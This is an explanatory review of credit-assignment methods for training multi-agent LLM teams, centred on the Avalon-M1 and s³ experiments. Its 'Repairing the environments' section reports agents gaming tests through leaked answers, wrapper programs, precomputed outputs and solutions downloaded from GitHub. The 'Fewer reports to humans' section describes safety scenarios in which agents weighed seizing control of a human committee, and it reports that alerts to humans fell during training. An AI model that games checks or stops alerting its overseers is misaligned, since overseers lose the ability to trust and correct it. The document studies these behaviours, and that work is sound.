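*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CCPO, which estimates an agent's contribution by comparing results with and without it. CCPO trains a Thinker, which writes out its reasoning, and a Solver, which reads that reasoning and answers. For every rollout of the pair, the Solver also answers once on its own. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's solo score, with the difference then rescaled. This discourages free-riding, because the Thinker gets no extra credit when the Solver would have succeeded anyway.

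Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver instead gets a mixture of the joint score and its solo score. The joint score gets more weight when the Thinker has been useful in the past.

Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score doesn't bias the Thinker's update, as long as the solo run doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Chen and colleagues call removal biased because it measures the value of having the agent there at all. The two results are compatible because removal shifts the credit for all of an agent's possible messages by the same amount. This doesn't change which message looks best, but it does distort comparisons between agents.

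The four models Li and colleagues trained with GRPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher on MATH500 with CCPO than with a shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed. One model's score on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, so gains of this size could be chance. CCPO also used more compute than the shared reward.

### Averaging over all subsets

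Measuring an agent's contribution by removing it gives the wrong credit when agents duplicate each other's work. If two agents both find the answer, removing either one doesn't change the team's result, so both get zero credit even though the team needed one of them. This is likely to happen often in a swarm of copies.

The Shapley value, from game theory, solves this by averaging an agent's contribution over every subset of the other agents. For a team of N agents, agent m's value is

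φₘ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with m) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all subsets that don't include m, and v(S) is the score S would get as a team. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the agents in S come before m when the agents join in random order. If two agents each find the answer alone, each contributes only when it joins before the other, so each gets ½. In the debt-ratio example, the finder and the calculator also get ½ each and the background writer gets 0.

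The number of subsets to test roughly doubles with each additional agent. Excluding the full team and the empty one, there are 6 subsets for three agents, 1,022 for ten and about a billion for thirty. Many of these are also odd teams, such as a calculator with no accounts, and their scores are a poor guide to how the full team works.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces a method called SHARP, which is based on this formula but doesn't compute it. Instead, SHARP masks one worker at a time and subtracts the resulting score from the original one. This is a form of removal, so it has the same problem with duplicated work. Masking may also leave traces of the worker, for instance if the planner has already quoted that worker's findings.

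SHARP averaged 32.6% on four question-answering tests, against 30.8% for a similar method with a shared reward. On one of these tests, training with a shared reward scored 47.0%. Separate credit for the planner alone raised this to 47.6%, for the workers alone to 48.0%, and for both to 50.8%.

After training, masking a worker would have lowered the score in 13% of calls and raised it in 4%. In the other 83%, the worker's measured credit was zero, so this kind of credit provides no information about most calls. SHARP therefore also gives every agent the shared reward and a smaller reward for valid tool calls.

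| Method | Extra runs per team rollout | Main source of bias | Reported gain over shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running from a saved point (C3) | Alternatives × continuations for each message, but only from that point on | None if the record is complete | 8.3 points on MATH500 with short messages, about 1 point on four tests with longer ones |
| Removing an agent (CCPO) | One for each agent removed | Measures the agent's presence and misses duplicated work | 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH500, mixed elsewhere |
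| Full Shapley value | 2^N − 2 | Depends on unrealistic small teams | No result in these studies |
| Shapley shortcut (SHARP) | One masked run per worker | As for removal, plus traces of the masked worker | 1.8 points on average over four tests |

### Giving each agent its own baseline

Some of the instability that Moonshot worried about has a simpler remedy. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that agents in a team don't all act equally often, so comparing every action with the same group average can make one agent's updates far too large.

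Suppose seven of eight rollouts succeed with one search each, while the eighth fails after seven searches. The mean score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the searcher's actions get an advantage of +0.38 in each success and −2.65 in the failure. Half of the searcher's 14 actions come from the failed rollout, so the average advantage across all 14 is −1.13. This constant push against searching doesn't help the model learn which searches were good.

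Dr. MAS calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each agent, over that agent's own actions:

A = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

Here R is the team's score, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of R over the actions of agent k. In the example, both are 0.5 for the searcher, so its advantages become +1 and −1, which average zero. Their average square falls from 3.6 to 1. In general, the shared baseline multiplies the average squared size of agent k's updates by roughly (σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R for the whole group.

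In the clearest case, Feng and colleagues trained a team of three agents with separate weights to answer questions by searching. With the shared baseline, the team stopped calling the search agent and averaged 28.0%. With separate baselines it averaged 43.8%, slightly more than a single trained agent at 42.1%. Separate baselines also raised scores by 1 to 2.4 points in the other three search set-ups, which did not collapse, and by 2.2 to 4.5 points in four mathematics set-ups.

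The method needs no extra rollouts. However, it doesn't identify what each agent contributed, since every agent in a rollout still receives the same R. It also has no effect when all the agents in a team act equally often.

### What remains affordable in a large swarm

With dozens of agents, the compute needed for counterfactual credit depends mostly on how the agents communicate. Suppose a coordinator writes 20,000 tokens and 20 subagents write 50,000 each. If each subagent reports only once, a developer can delete one report and let the coordinator finish again, reusing the other 19. Doing this for every subagent takes at most 400,000 more tokens, or 39% of the original rollout, as long as the coordinator doesn't start new subagents. If the agents message each other throughout, removing one changes what all the others do, so the developer has to rerun the remaining team for each subagent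 removed. That takes about 19 times as many tokens as the original rollout.

In a long rollout, early decisions take the most time to re-run. Testing a different final report may take minutes, but testing a different division of the work means repeating nearly the whole task, possibly for hours. These early decisions are also the ones a coordinator most needs to learn. C3 is therefore practical for a few late messages in a large swarm, but not for every message.

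LEAD-RL's judge needs much less compute, because it reads at most 24,000 characters (roughly 6,000 tokens) per report, however long the subagent worked. Only 8,000 of those characters are evidence, which is very little for a subagent that has worked for hours. Under the rubric, the judge should choose neutral when support is unclear, so longer work will probably bring more neutral grades and move LEAD-RL back towards shared credit. The judge also needs a reference answer, which many open-ended tasks don't have.

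*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) describes another method that takes little compute, in which agents take turns and attach a bid to each turn. After the rollout, the last agent passes a share of the reward, set by the bid, to the agent before it and keeps the rest. Each earlier agent does the same with what it receives. With a reward of 1 and three bids of 0.5, the agents keep 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, starting from the last. This takes no extra runs, but an agent that did nothing useful still gets a share.

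Most counterfactual methods can't be used when agents act in the outside world. A developer can restore a saved conversation, but can't unsend an email or undo a purchase. Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers outside information only if the system records and restores it, or draws it afresh from the same distribution. Search results may come close to meeting that condition, but replies from a customer who has already read the email don't. Measuring an agent's contribution by removing it has the same problem whenever the remaining agents have to act again. A developer could train in a simulated inbox or shop, but the accuracy of the credit would then depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

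For large swarms that act in the world, this leaves separate baselines, which add almost no compute, and a judge in cases where someone can check the agents' reports. Developers can also accept the noise of a shared reward and run more rollouts, as with Avalon-M1. Exact message-level credit remains rare. Of the 84 works in Zhang's survey of orchestration traces, which runs to May 2026, only C3 explicitly estimates it by counterfactuals.

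## Avalon-M1: nine agents trained on one shared reward

In 2026, the AI company General Reasoning trained teams of up to nine agents without estimating any agent's individual contribution. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, November 2026) calls the method reinforcement learning from collective rewards (RLCR). As in s³, every token that any agent writes gets the team's advantage. General Reasoning dealt with the resulting noise mainly by using very large batches. The paper directly tests Moonshot's reasons for freezing subagents, which were unclear credit and instability.

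### How a team is set up

The trained model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. General Reasoning started from the base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and first trained it to imitate 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. General Reasoning kept this set small to leave reinforcement learning more room to change how the agents work.

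One agent, the CEO, receives the task and a limit, from zero to eight, on how many specialists it can employ at once. It plans the team, writes a role and a description for each specialist and decides which tools each one gets. It can hire and fire throughout the task. All the agents run on the same weights, so a tester and a programmer differ only in their instructions and what they have read and written since.

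Avalon's specialists usually stay for the whole task and talk to each other, whereas K2.5's subagents each return one message to their coordinator. The specialists share files, an archive for longer documents and a message board with channels. For each channel, an agent chooses whether to receive new posts in full, as snippets or not at all. Agents can also send private messages and read everything a teammate has read or written so far. New messages arrive between an agent's turns, so they don't interrupt a running command.

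### One score for the whole team

A rollout's score is the sum of all the rewards its agents earn:

R = Σₖ Σₜ rₖ,ₜ

Here k indexes the agents and t indexes the tokens each one writes. The system runs 16 rollouts of each task and computes group-relative advantages from their scores, dropping any group whose scores are all equal. For betting and trading tasks, it uses a different formula based on the logarithm of a team's wealth, which limits how heavily a bankruptcy counts.

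All 16 rollouts in a group have the same hiring budget, so the update never compares a team with a lone agent on the same task. The model can learn to run a team of a given size, but it isn't directly trained to judge when a team is worth using, and the user has to choose the size.

The CEO could still ignore its budget and work alone. Moonshot tried to prevent this failure, called serial collapse, with a bonus for starting subagents. General Reasoning instead deducts a penalty for each specialist the CEO could have hired but didn't. If the penalty were 0.05 per specialist, a CEO with a budget of eight that hired three would lose 0.25. Moonshot reduced its bonus to zero during training, but Zarov and colleagues don't describe phasing out the penalty. Because the penalty encourages hiring, the number of specialists the CEO hires is poor evidence that the extra agents were useful.

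The recipe penalizes some individual mistakes. If a turn contains a malformed tool call or a call that returns an error, each token in that turn receives a small penalty. The system also excludes text that repeats the same few words many times. These rules correct obvious faults but don't estimate how much an agent helped.

### Why long tasks need partial scores

A team can take many hours to rewrite a chess engine in another programming language. If the reward is 1 for a finished engine and 0 for anything else, nearly every attempt under a two-hour limit scores 0, and the model learns almost nothing. General Reasoning therefore favours tasks in which a team can score before it finishes, which it calls anytime-return tasks. The score can be the share of tests the current program passes in a software task, or the profit so far in a trading task.

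If four teams pass 20%, 30%, 40% and 70% of the tests before time runs out, their scores have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of about 19 points, which gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The update can then favour what the fastest team did, even though no team has finished and a complete program may still be hours away. In one training rollout, the lead engineer of a chess-engine team reported 1,150 of 1,270 tests passing after 187 minutes. Under a 0-or-1 reward, that result would have scored 0, the same as an empty file.

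Under partial scoring, a team that spends its first two hours on a sound design can score below one that rushes through the easy tests. General Reasoning raised the time limit from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end, which gives slower groundwork more time to improve the score. Partial scoring also requires tasks where unfinished work has value, which half of a mathematical proof may not.

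The deadline also makes speed valuable. Without it, a lone agent that passes 70% of the tests in ten hours earns as much reward as a team that does so in two. With a two-hour limit, the team earns more, and everything it did gets credit, including delegation and useful messages.

Moonshot gets a similar effect by counting critical steps. General Reasoning counts time, but measured time varies with how busy its computers are, so it calculates a "derived latency" instead. Each agent's clock advances one second for every 50 tokens the agent writes or 15,000 new tokens it reads, plus the time its tools take. When the CEO hires a specialist, the specialist's clock starts at the CEO's current time. When an agent receives a message sent at a later time than its own clock shows, its clock moves forward to that time. The length of the rollout is the latest time on any agent's clock.

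Suppose a CEO writes 3,000 tokens of planning, hires two specialists who work in parallel and write 30,000 and 45,000 tokens, and then writes a final 6,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, leaving out reading and tools, this takes 60 + 900 + 120 seconds, or 18 minutes. One agent writing the same 84,000 tokens would need 28 minutes.

The incentive works only when the limit affects a team's score, because two teams with the same score get the same reward even if one finishes an hour earlier. In a typical update, only 35% to 50% of rollouts reached the limit.

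### Large batches and old rollouts

In the simple model of a shared reward, a team rollout provides about as much information as a solo rollout, however many agents take part, so a developer needs many rollouts. General Reasoning began with 3,200 rollouts per update (200 groups of 16) and ended with up to 14,400 (900 groups). LEAD-RL used 128. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so on a single kind of task, an average over 14,400 rollouts would have about a tenth of the noise of an average over 128.

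Avalon's tasks, however, come from 147 environments, which cover software, science, finance, health care, games and office work. If the 900 groups in each update were spread evenly, each environment would get only about six. Zarov and colleagues list this variety as a source of noise, alongside long episodes and large teams. They estimate that even 900 groups were well below the critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches bring little gain. They also doubt that the shared advantage alone would be enough for hundreds of agents.

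To avoid running rollouts on tasks from which the agents would learn nothing, the training system picks environments whose average score has been rising or falling. Within them, it favours tasks on which the scores of recent attempts varied. A task on which all 16 teams got the same score moves towards the back of the queue. This automatically selects tasks of medium difficulty. Over the whole run, training used 30,509 of the 2.2 million tasks available.

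Long rollouts would also leave expensive chips idle for hours if every update had to wait for the slowest team. To avoid this, General Reasoning starts new groups continuously, so a team can begin under one version of the model and finish under a later one. Its tokens are then stale, since the model being trained might no longer write them. The update corrects for this by weighting each token by its current probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote it, capped at 5. A token that has become ten times as likely therefore gets a weight of 5, whereas s³ drops it.

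General Reasoning set no limit on how old a rollout could be, and scores still rose. Team training can evidently tolerate some stale rollouts, although fresher ones might have worked better.

The same chips alternate between generating rollouts and computing updates. Generation pauses during an update, but programs and searches the agents have already started keep running. Agents waiting for a message use no chip time, and the system can move their stored context off the chips to make room for others. These measures matter more for teams than for single agents because specialists often wait for each other.

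Zarov and colleagues don't report how many chips the run used, how long it took or what it cost, but the published figures give an idea of the workload. Rollouts lasted 2.5 hours on average by the end of training, so one of the largest updates needed about 36,000 hours of team activity, with up to nine agents working in each of those hours. If each team wrote 500,000 tokens, the update would use 7.2 billion tokens.

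The run was clearly far larger than the $50 example from Hugging Face, but Zarov and colleagues say its reinforcement learning used several orders of magnitude less compute than frontier training runs. For comparison, MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes training a 3-trillion-parameter model on 10,000 accelerators. The cost of General Reasoning's run is missing from the evidence, so a developer deciding between prompting and training can't weigh the gains against it.

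### Repairing the environments

Any reinforcement learning run can reward cheating, but a shared advantage rewards the whole team for it. If one team in a group of 16 finds a trick that scores 1 and the rest score 0, every token from the winning team gets an advantage of +3.87, including tokens from specialists that played no part in the trick.

General Reasoning inspected rollouts every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 agent sessions each time. It merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories. In 60 environments, error messages or feedback revealed part of the answer or the names of hidden tests. A team that had to build a database server in Rust submitted a small Rust program that started a Python server. On another task, to build a C compiler, one agent used an existing compiler to prepare a table of outputs for the public test programs. This table scored 1,247, compared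 with 289 for the best honest attempt.

When General Reasoning blocked one way of looking up a solution, the agents often found another. In one set of programming tasks, the correct solution was still in the project's stored history. After General Reasoning removed it, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

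Some repairs were necessary because agents working at the same time interfered with each other through shared files, counters or graders, which happened in 24 environments. Many public environments come from single-agent training, so developers who want to train teams on them first have to find and fix such faults. General Reasoning had problems with nearly all the open environments it used, including missing solutions, incomplete instructions and cheating. It plans to release repaired versions, which would reduce the work needed for the next team-training run.

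### What 200 updates achieved

Scores on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% after imitation to 51.8% after 200 updates. Twelve of the benchmarks improved. The largest gain was 20.1 points on DRACO-Internal, a test of research reports. These figures average over a lone agent and teams with two, four and eight hires, so they measure the model's overall improvement but not how much of it came from teamwork.

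The final model scored 3.6 points higher on average with eight hires than alone. Its score rose on 12 benchmarks and fell on four. More than half of the total gain came from two benchmarks. The score rose from 23.8% to 39.0% on olympiad proofs and from 21.4% to 37.0% on professional tasks in JobBench. The average gain on the other 14 was 1.9 points.

Two models that had not trained in this harness scored lower with a team than alone. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, lost 2.7 points, and Inkling Small, a larger model, lost 5.2. Each did worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

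These losses are good evidence that models need practice with this particular harness, but weaker evidence that they have to learn how to use teams in general and that extra agents can otherwise do harm. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may have struggled because the harness was unfamiliar. Even when working alone, both scored lower in it than in OpenCode, an ordinary programming harness. In LEAD-RL's harness, three stronger models gained 6 to 9 points from subagents without any training in it.

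Eight hires lowered the score on two of the three coding benchmarks. It fell from 48.3% to 41.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and from 27.5% to 23.5% on the hard part of SWE-Bench Pro V2, which requires changes to existing software. It barely changed on ProgramBench, where agents must rebuild whole programs.

Either loss could be due to chance, because each benchmark had only one run per task and the losses were 6 of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench and 2 of 51 on SWE-Bench Pro. Still, a lack of practice should have mattered least in coding, because 48 of the 147 training environments involved software. Changes to one program may depend on each other too closely for nine agents to divide the work.

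### The team against equal numbers of tokens or agents

A team of nine writes far more than a single agent, and writing more often improves answers even without teamwork. General Reasoning therefore ran two controls with the same trained model. In the first, a single agent couldn't submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the second, a form of best-of-N, eight agents worked independently, and another copy of the model read their attempts and picked one.

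| Benchmark | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
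| BrowseComp-Internal (facts that are hard to find) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| FrontierFinance (financial analysis) | 38.1% | 42.9% | 42.4% | 42.5% | 43.7% | 41.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard part | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Average of all 14 benchmarks with both controls | 52.2% | 56.7% | 57.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

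The eight-hire team beat the ordinary single agent on 11 benchmarks where both controls were available. On those benchmarks, a single agent given the same number of tokens as the team recovered about four fifths of the gain. Across all 14 benchmarks, the team finished 0.4 points ahead of the equal-token agent and 0.8 points ahead of the independent agents. Most of the accuracy gain therefore comes from generating more text, which a developer can do without training a team.

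The averages combine tasks with opposite results. The team beat the independent agents by 11.8 points on JobBench and 7.0 on DRACO-Internal, where agents have to combine separate pieces of work. The independent agents won by 7.8 points on BrowseComp-Internal, where at least one of the eight searches often finds the answer and the selector only has to pick it.

Smaller teams did slightly better than the largest. Teams with four hired specialists had the highest average score, and teams with two also beat teams with eight. On the olympiad proofs, scores fell by 6.2 points when the number of specialists went from four to eight. Teams with eight might do better than the smaller teams with more training.

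### How much time a team saves

Zarov and colleagues compared times on 12 benchmarks. The eight-hire team took about a third as long as the single agent with equal tokens, and under 60% as long as the eight independent agents. On an olympiad problem, the team took 48 minutes and the single agent took 132. The single agent has to write all its tokens one after another, whereas only 26% to 50% of the team's tokens usually lie on the critical path. The independent agents also work in parallel, but the selector can't read all eight attempts until the slowest agent has finished its whole attempt.

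The threefold saving is partly due to the design of the control. The single agent had to keep writing until it had used as many tokens as the team, even if it could have submitted an equally good answer earlier. An ordinary single agent, free to stop at any point, was often faster than the team. The team took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long as this agent on 11 of the benchmarks, and about three times as long on HealthBench, where a trial lasts less than three minutes and hiring takes up much of that time.

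Two further experiments compare scores after equal time. On DRACO-Internal, General Reasoning gave a single agent and a team 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes for research. The team scored lower than the single agent at three minutes, when hiring and planning took up too much of the time, and higher at the longer limits. Neither had a time limit for writing the final report, so the experiment tests parallel research but not how quickly they produce a complete answer.

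The other experiment used EdgeBench, a set of open-ended research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours. The single agent led at first. Teams with two and four hires overtook it after about 24 minutes and stayed ahead, ending at 19.2% and 19.8%, compared with 18.5% for the single agent. The team with eight hires never pulled ahead and ended at 18.1%.

All these times are derived latencies, calculated as if every agent writes at 50 tokens a second no matter how many are active. A provider can come close to that speed only with enough spare chips. Parallel work shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens, which the customer or the provider still has to pay for.

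### The missing solo run

The two controls equalise the compute the model may use to answer a question, but not the compute General Reasoning used to train it. Jha and colleagues object that Avalon-M1 doesn't show that coordination improves on best-of-N with a solo model trained with the same amount of compute. Such a model might have learned to search, program or check its work better than Avalon does, in which case eight copies of it could beat the team.

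About 20% of Avalon's training rollouts used a single agent, and these produced about 10% of the training tokens. A team rollout therefore used about 2.25 times as many tokens as a solo rollout on average. This ratio is well below the number of agents in the larger teams, probably because agents divide the work, wait for each other and face the same deadline. If all the rollouts had been solo, the same number of tokens would have been enough for about twice as many.

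Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare team rollouts with solo rollouts, and say they lacked the compute. After team training, Avalon was still strong when working alone, beating Nemotron 3 Super on 17 of 18 benchmarks. The two models started from the same base, but their developers then used different tasks and methods, so this result can't show whether Avalon learned more or less from team rollouts than it would have from solo ones. The s³ experiments include the matched comparison, though with much smaller models and simpler tasks.

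Avalon's results show that a shared reward can train every agent in a team of nine without a collapse, even on tasks that last for hours. Moonshot's worry about instability therefore doesn't hold in general, at least with batches this large. But without a solo run for comparison, the results don't show whether joint training is the best use of the compute.

### What the teams learned to do

In environments where the teams had to build software from scratch, the share of hires who were lead engineers also rose during training, from about 1% in the first 80 updates to 11% by the end. The leads mostly build, and they make twice as many productive tool calls as other specialists. The CEO looks at a lead's work 25 times as often as at anyone else's.

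Opening plans changed similarly. The share that divided the program into components and gave each to a different agent fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%. Across all environments, the share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In one mathematics task, a critic found a counterexample to a claim in a teammate's proof, and the team submitted another member's proof, which got full marks.

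Training only the CEO might also have produced more leads and testers, because the CEO decides whom to hire and how to divide the work. But the specialists picked up a habit that frozen subagents couldn't have learned. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

Zarov and colleagues didn't test which of these changes raised the scores. Late in training, on long tasks, they compared teams by the share of working time each spent on messages, hiring and reading each other's work. Teams that spent almost no time on this scored below average, as did those that spent more than 40%. The best range was 5% to 15% for small teams and 15% to 20% for large ones. But difficult tasks may force a team to communicate more, so the comparison doesn't prove that a different amount would have helped.

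The time agents spend on coordination affects how large future swarms can be. If each link between two agents takes a fraction c of each agent's time, and everyone talks to everyone, an agent in a team of n spends c(n − 1) of its time on coordination, which keeps growing with n. In a hierarchy, which has only n − 1 links in total, the average is 2c(n − 1)/n, which levels off at 2c.

Avalon's teams followed the second pattern more closely. Coordination took 12% of working time with a budget of one specialist and 30% with eight. The hierarchy formula fits best with c at about 0.16, which would put the limit for very large teams at roughly 32%. That limit is an extrapolation, because no team had more than nine members at a time. The good fit also depends partly on counting use of the shared archive as coordination.

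### Fewer reports to humans

General Reasoning also tested how Avalon teams behave when something is seriously wrong. It ran three invented situations, each 30 times at ten points during training. In one, the agents could take control away from a human committee. In another, teammates urged them to attack a simulated model-hosting service to get credit for a task they couldn't solve. In the third, engineers were asked to sign a falsified safety report. In each case, the agents could refuse and could also alert someone outside the team.

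| Situation | Refusals throughout training | Reported to humans at update 50 | Reported at update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from the committee | All 2,400 agents | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Cyberattack | All runs | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Falsified safety report | At least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |

The agents kept refusing, but in the first two situations they almost stopped telling anyone. Reports about the falsified document fell to 36% around update 165 and then recovered, so they showed no clear change over the whole period.

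The agents mostly still recognised the problem. In the committee scenario, at every stage, between 88% and 98% considered taking control and decided against it. In the cyberattack scenario, agents thought about alerting the humans in nearly all runs until update 180, but in 70% of runs by update 200.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team. Under a deadline, an unrewarded report also takes time from rewarded work. They didn't test this explanation, and without a solo run it isn't clear that the shared reward is the cause. Long training on ordinary single-agent tasks might have the same effect. The cyberattack test also changed slightly near the end, when a different version of the model played the teammates who urged the attack. But reporting had already fallen to 0–3% by update 150.

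Training on a shared reward didn't make the agents more trusting either. In one game, each of eight agents could take a safe payoff or try for a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share that tried to cooperate fell from 98% to 56% during training, and the agents increasingly reasoned that the others might not join in. In a second game, where they paid into a common pool, contributions stayed at 94% to 97% when agents could punish each other for holding back. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81% midway through training and ended at about half.

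The decline in reporting could become a reason to delay joint training. Nobody can read every message in a large swarm, so people may depend on the agents to report problems. General Reasoning plans to try rewarding such reports during training.

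## The s³ experiments: trained teams against independent agents on equal budgets

Avalon-M1 leaves open whether a developer with a fixed training budget should spend it on teams or on a single agent. Jha and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, tested this on a small scale in November 2026. They trained both teams of four and solo agents on the same number of agent runs, then compared each team with an equal number of solo agents working independently.

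### Why best-of-N is the comparison that matters

Running more agents raises the success rate even if they never communicate. If four copies of an agent that succeeds 39% of the time made independent attempts, at least one would succeed 86% of the time. A team of four with a success rate of 80% would therefore do worse than four independent agents, even though its success rate is about twice that of a single agent.

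Extra copies of a model usually help less than they would if they failed independently, because they tend to fail on the same problems. In the s³ maze task, the solo agent succeeded in about 39% of its attempts late in training, and four copies together solved 80% of new mazes.

Teams can beat best-of-N without joint training. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) prompted copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to share findings while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Teams of five completed 8.0% of the games, against 2.2% for the best of five independent agents, and it took 33 independent agents to match them. But the independent agents led until each had written about 400,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents couldn't easily tell whether they were making progress, teams of two did no better than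 two independent agents. Joint training therefore has to beat both independent agents and prompted teams, but the s³ experiments mainly test it against independent agents.

### Equal numbers of agent runs

The maze experiment gives both kinds of training the same problems, token allowances and optimizer settings.

| Per update | Team training | Solo training |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 16 | 16 |
| Attempts at each maze | 8 teams of four | 32 single agents |
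| Agent runs | 512 | 512 |
| Token allowance per agent | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Separate scores for each maze | 8 | 32 |

Over 200 updates, each side gets 102,400 agent runs. Solo training has the advantage in the last row of the table, since it gets four times as many scores from the same number of runs. This difference results from the shared reward, so a fair comparison should include it.

When testing with N agents, Jha and colleagues again give every agent the same allowance. The solo agents succeed if any of them reaches the exit. Best-of-N is at its strongest here because no selector has to choose between the agents' answers, unlike in Avalon's test with eight independent agents.

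### Pooling numbers and searching a maze

In the pooling task, four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, each receive a number from 1 to 99. The team has to list all four in ascending order, and it succeeds if at least one agent submits the correct list. Each agent has to send its own number, read the others and wait until every teammate has reported, which is harder than sorting four numbers. An agent working alone could only guess the other three numbers, so this task has no best-of-N comparison.

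In the maze task, four copies of Qwen3-1.7B look for an exit. Each junction has three doors leading deeper into the maze, and the next junction is ten moves away. After three levels there are 27 end rooms, one of which is the exit. The shortest route takes 30 moves. A full search can take 780 moves, which is usually too many for a single agent with 8,192 tokens. Each agent explores its own copy of the maze, and every copy lists the doors in the same order, so agents with similar habits tend to search the same rooms. Any agent can find the exit alone, and the attempt ends when one does.

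Agents in both tasks work at the same time and can message one teammate or all of them. They don't see each other's reasoning or search results. The instructions cover the tools and include general advice on cooperation.

Before reinforcement learning, the maze agents learned to imitate scripted explorers in smaller mazes. In the scripted teams, each explorer announced which branch it was taking and reported the branches it had finished. The solo agents imitated explorers that searched the same way without messages. The pooling teams started without demonstrations.

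### What a team earns

The reward for a team is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

where S is 1 if any agent succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of eight teams succeed and each uses half its tokens. They score 0.875 and the other six score 0. The advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58, the same as under a plain 0-or-1 reward.

The deduction changes the advantages only when successful teams use different amounts of tokens. If one of two successful teams uses 20% of its tokens and the other uses 80%, they score 0.95 and 0.80, and their advantages are +1.92 and +1.53.

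The deduction for token use matters much more once nearly every team succeeds. Suppose all eight teams in a group succeed, four using 20% of their tokens and four using 30%. Their scores are 0.95 and 0.925, but dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1. At a success rate of 93%, about 56% of groups of eight contain no failures, so over half of the groups train the model only to use fewer tokens. Pooling teams used roughly a third of their allowance at the start of training and about 3% at the end.

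### Why individual rewards silence the agents

Jha and colleagues compared the shared reward with two other ways to train pooling teams, giving each method the same number of attempts. One trains agents to imitate everything successful teams do, including their redundant messages, so the agents learn nothing from failures. The other lets agents communicate but rewards each agent only when its own list is correct.

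| Training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward (s³) | 1.6% | 93.2% |
| Imitating successful teams | 1.6% | 34.9% |
| Individual rewards | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Early in training, about half of the teams included an agent that never sent its number. In a few teams, every agent sent its number to everyone once. These teams succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that used private messages on the same problem. The shared reward gave every token in a team the same credit, with no estimate of individual contributions. With four agents and 256 team attempts per update, the difference in success was still large enough for the model to learn to share. By the end, teams sent an average of 4.2 messages to everyone and almost no private ones.

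Individual rewards create a conflict between an agent and its team, because sending a number helps only the sender's teammates. Suppose three agents send their numbers to a teammate that sends nothing, and that teammate is the only one of the 32 agents attempting the problem to get the list right. Its advantage is +5.57, while the three senders each get −0.18, so the update makes sharing less likely. Under the shared reward, all four would get +2.65.

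The training records fit this account. In the last 50 updates with individual rewards, agents that never sent a message were correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one. But teams with a silent agent succeeded less often. In the second half of training, about three quarters of failed teams had a silent agent.

The silent agents reasoned about their reward in only about 1% of their turns. A teammate's message interrupted many of them during a long first stretch of thinking, and they turned to their inbox and never sent their own number. Near the end of training, 54% of agents interrupted this way stayed silent, compared with 16% of the others. An early message also makes the recipient more likely to be right, so the timing may explain part of the link between silence and success. The individual reward reinforces silence in either case.

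Agents that pursue their own rewards can also make poor use of what they learn from each other. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) let agents with fixed weights work on separate tasks and copy useful options or written instructions from their peers. With equal token budgets, none of the models tested did clearly better when learning from peers than when learning independently. In one experiment, copied options were usually better than what the agent had found alone, but agents that could copy explored less.

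### What helps in the maze

The maze is the direct test of a trained team against solo training. All the success rates below are for four agents.

| Training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, with messages (s³) | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual rewards, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Shared reward, without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Solo training, best-of-four | 81.8% | 80.2% |

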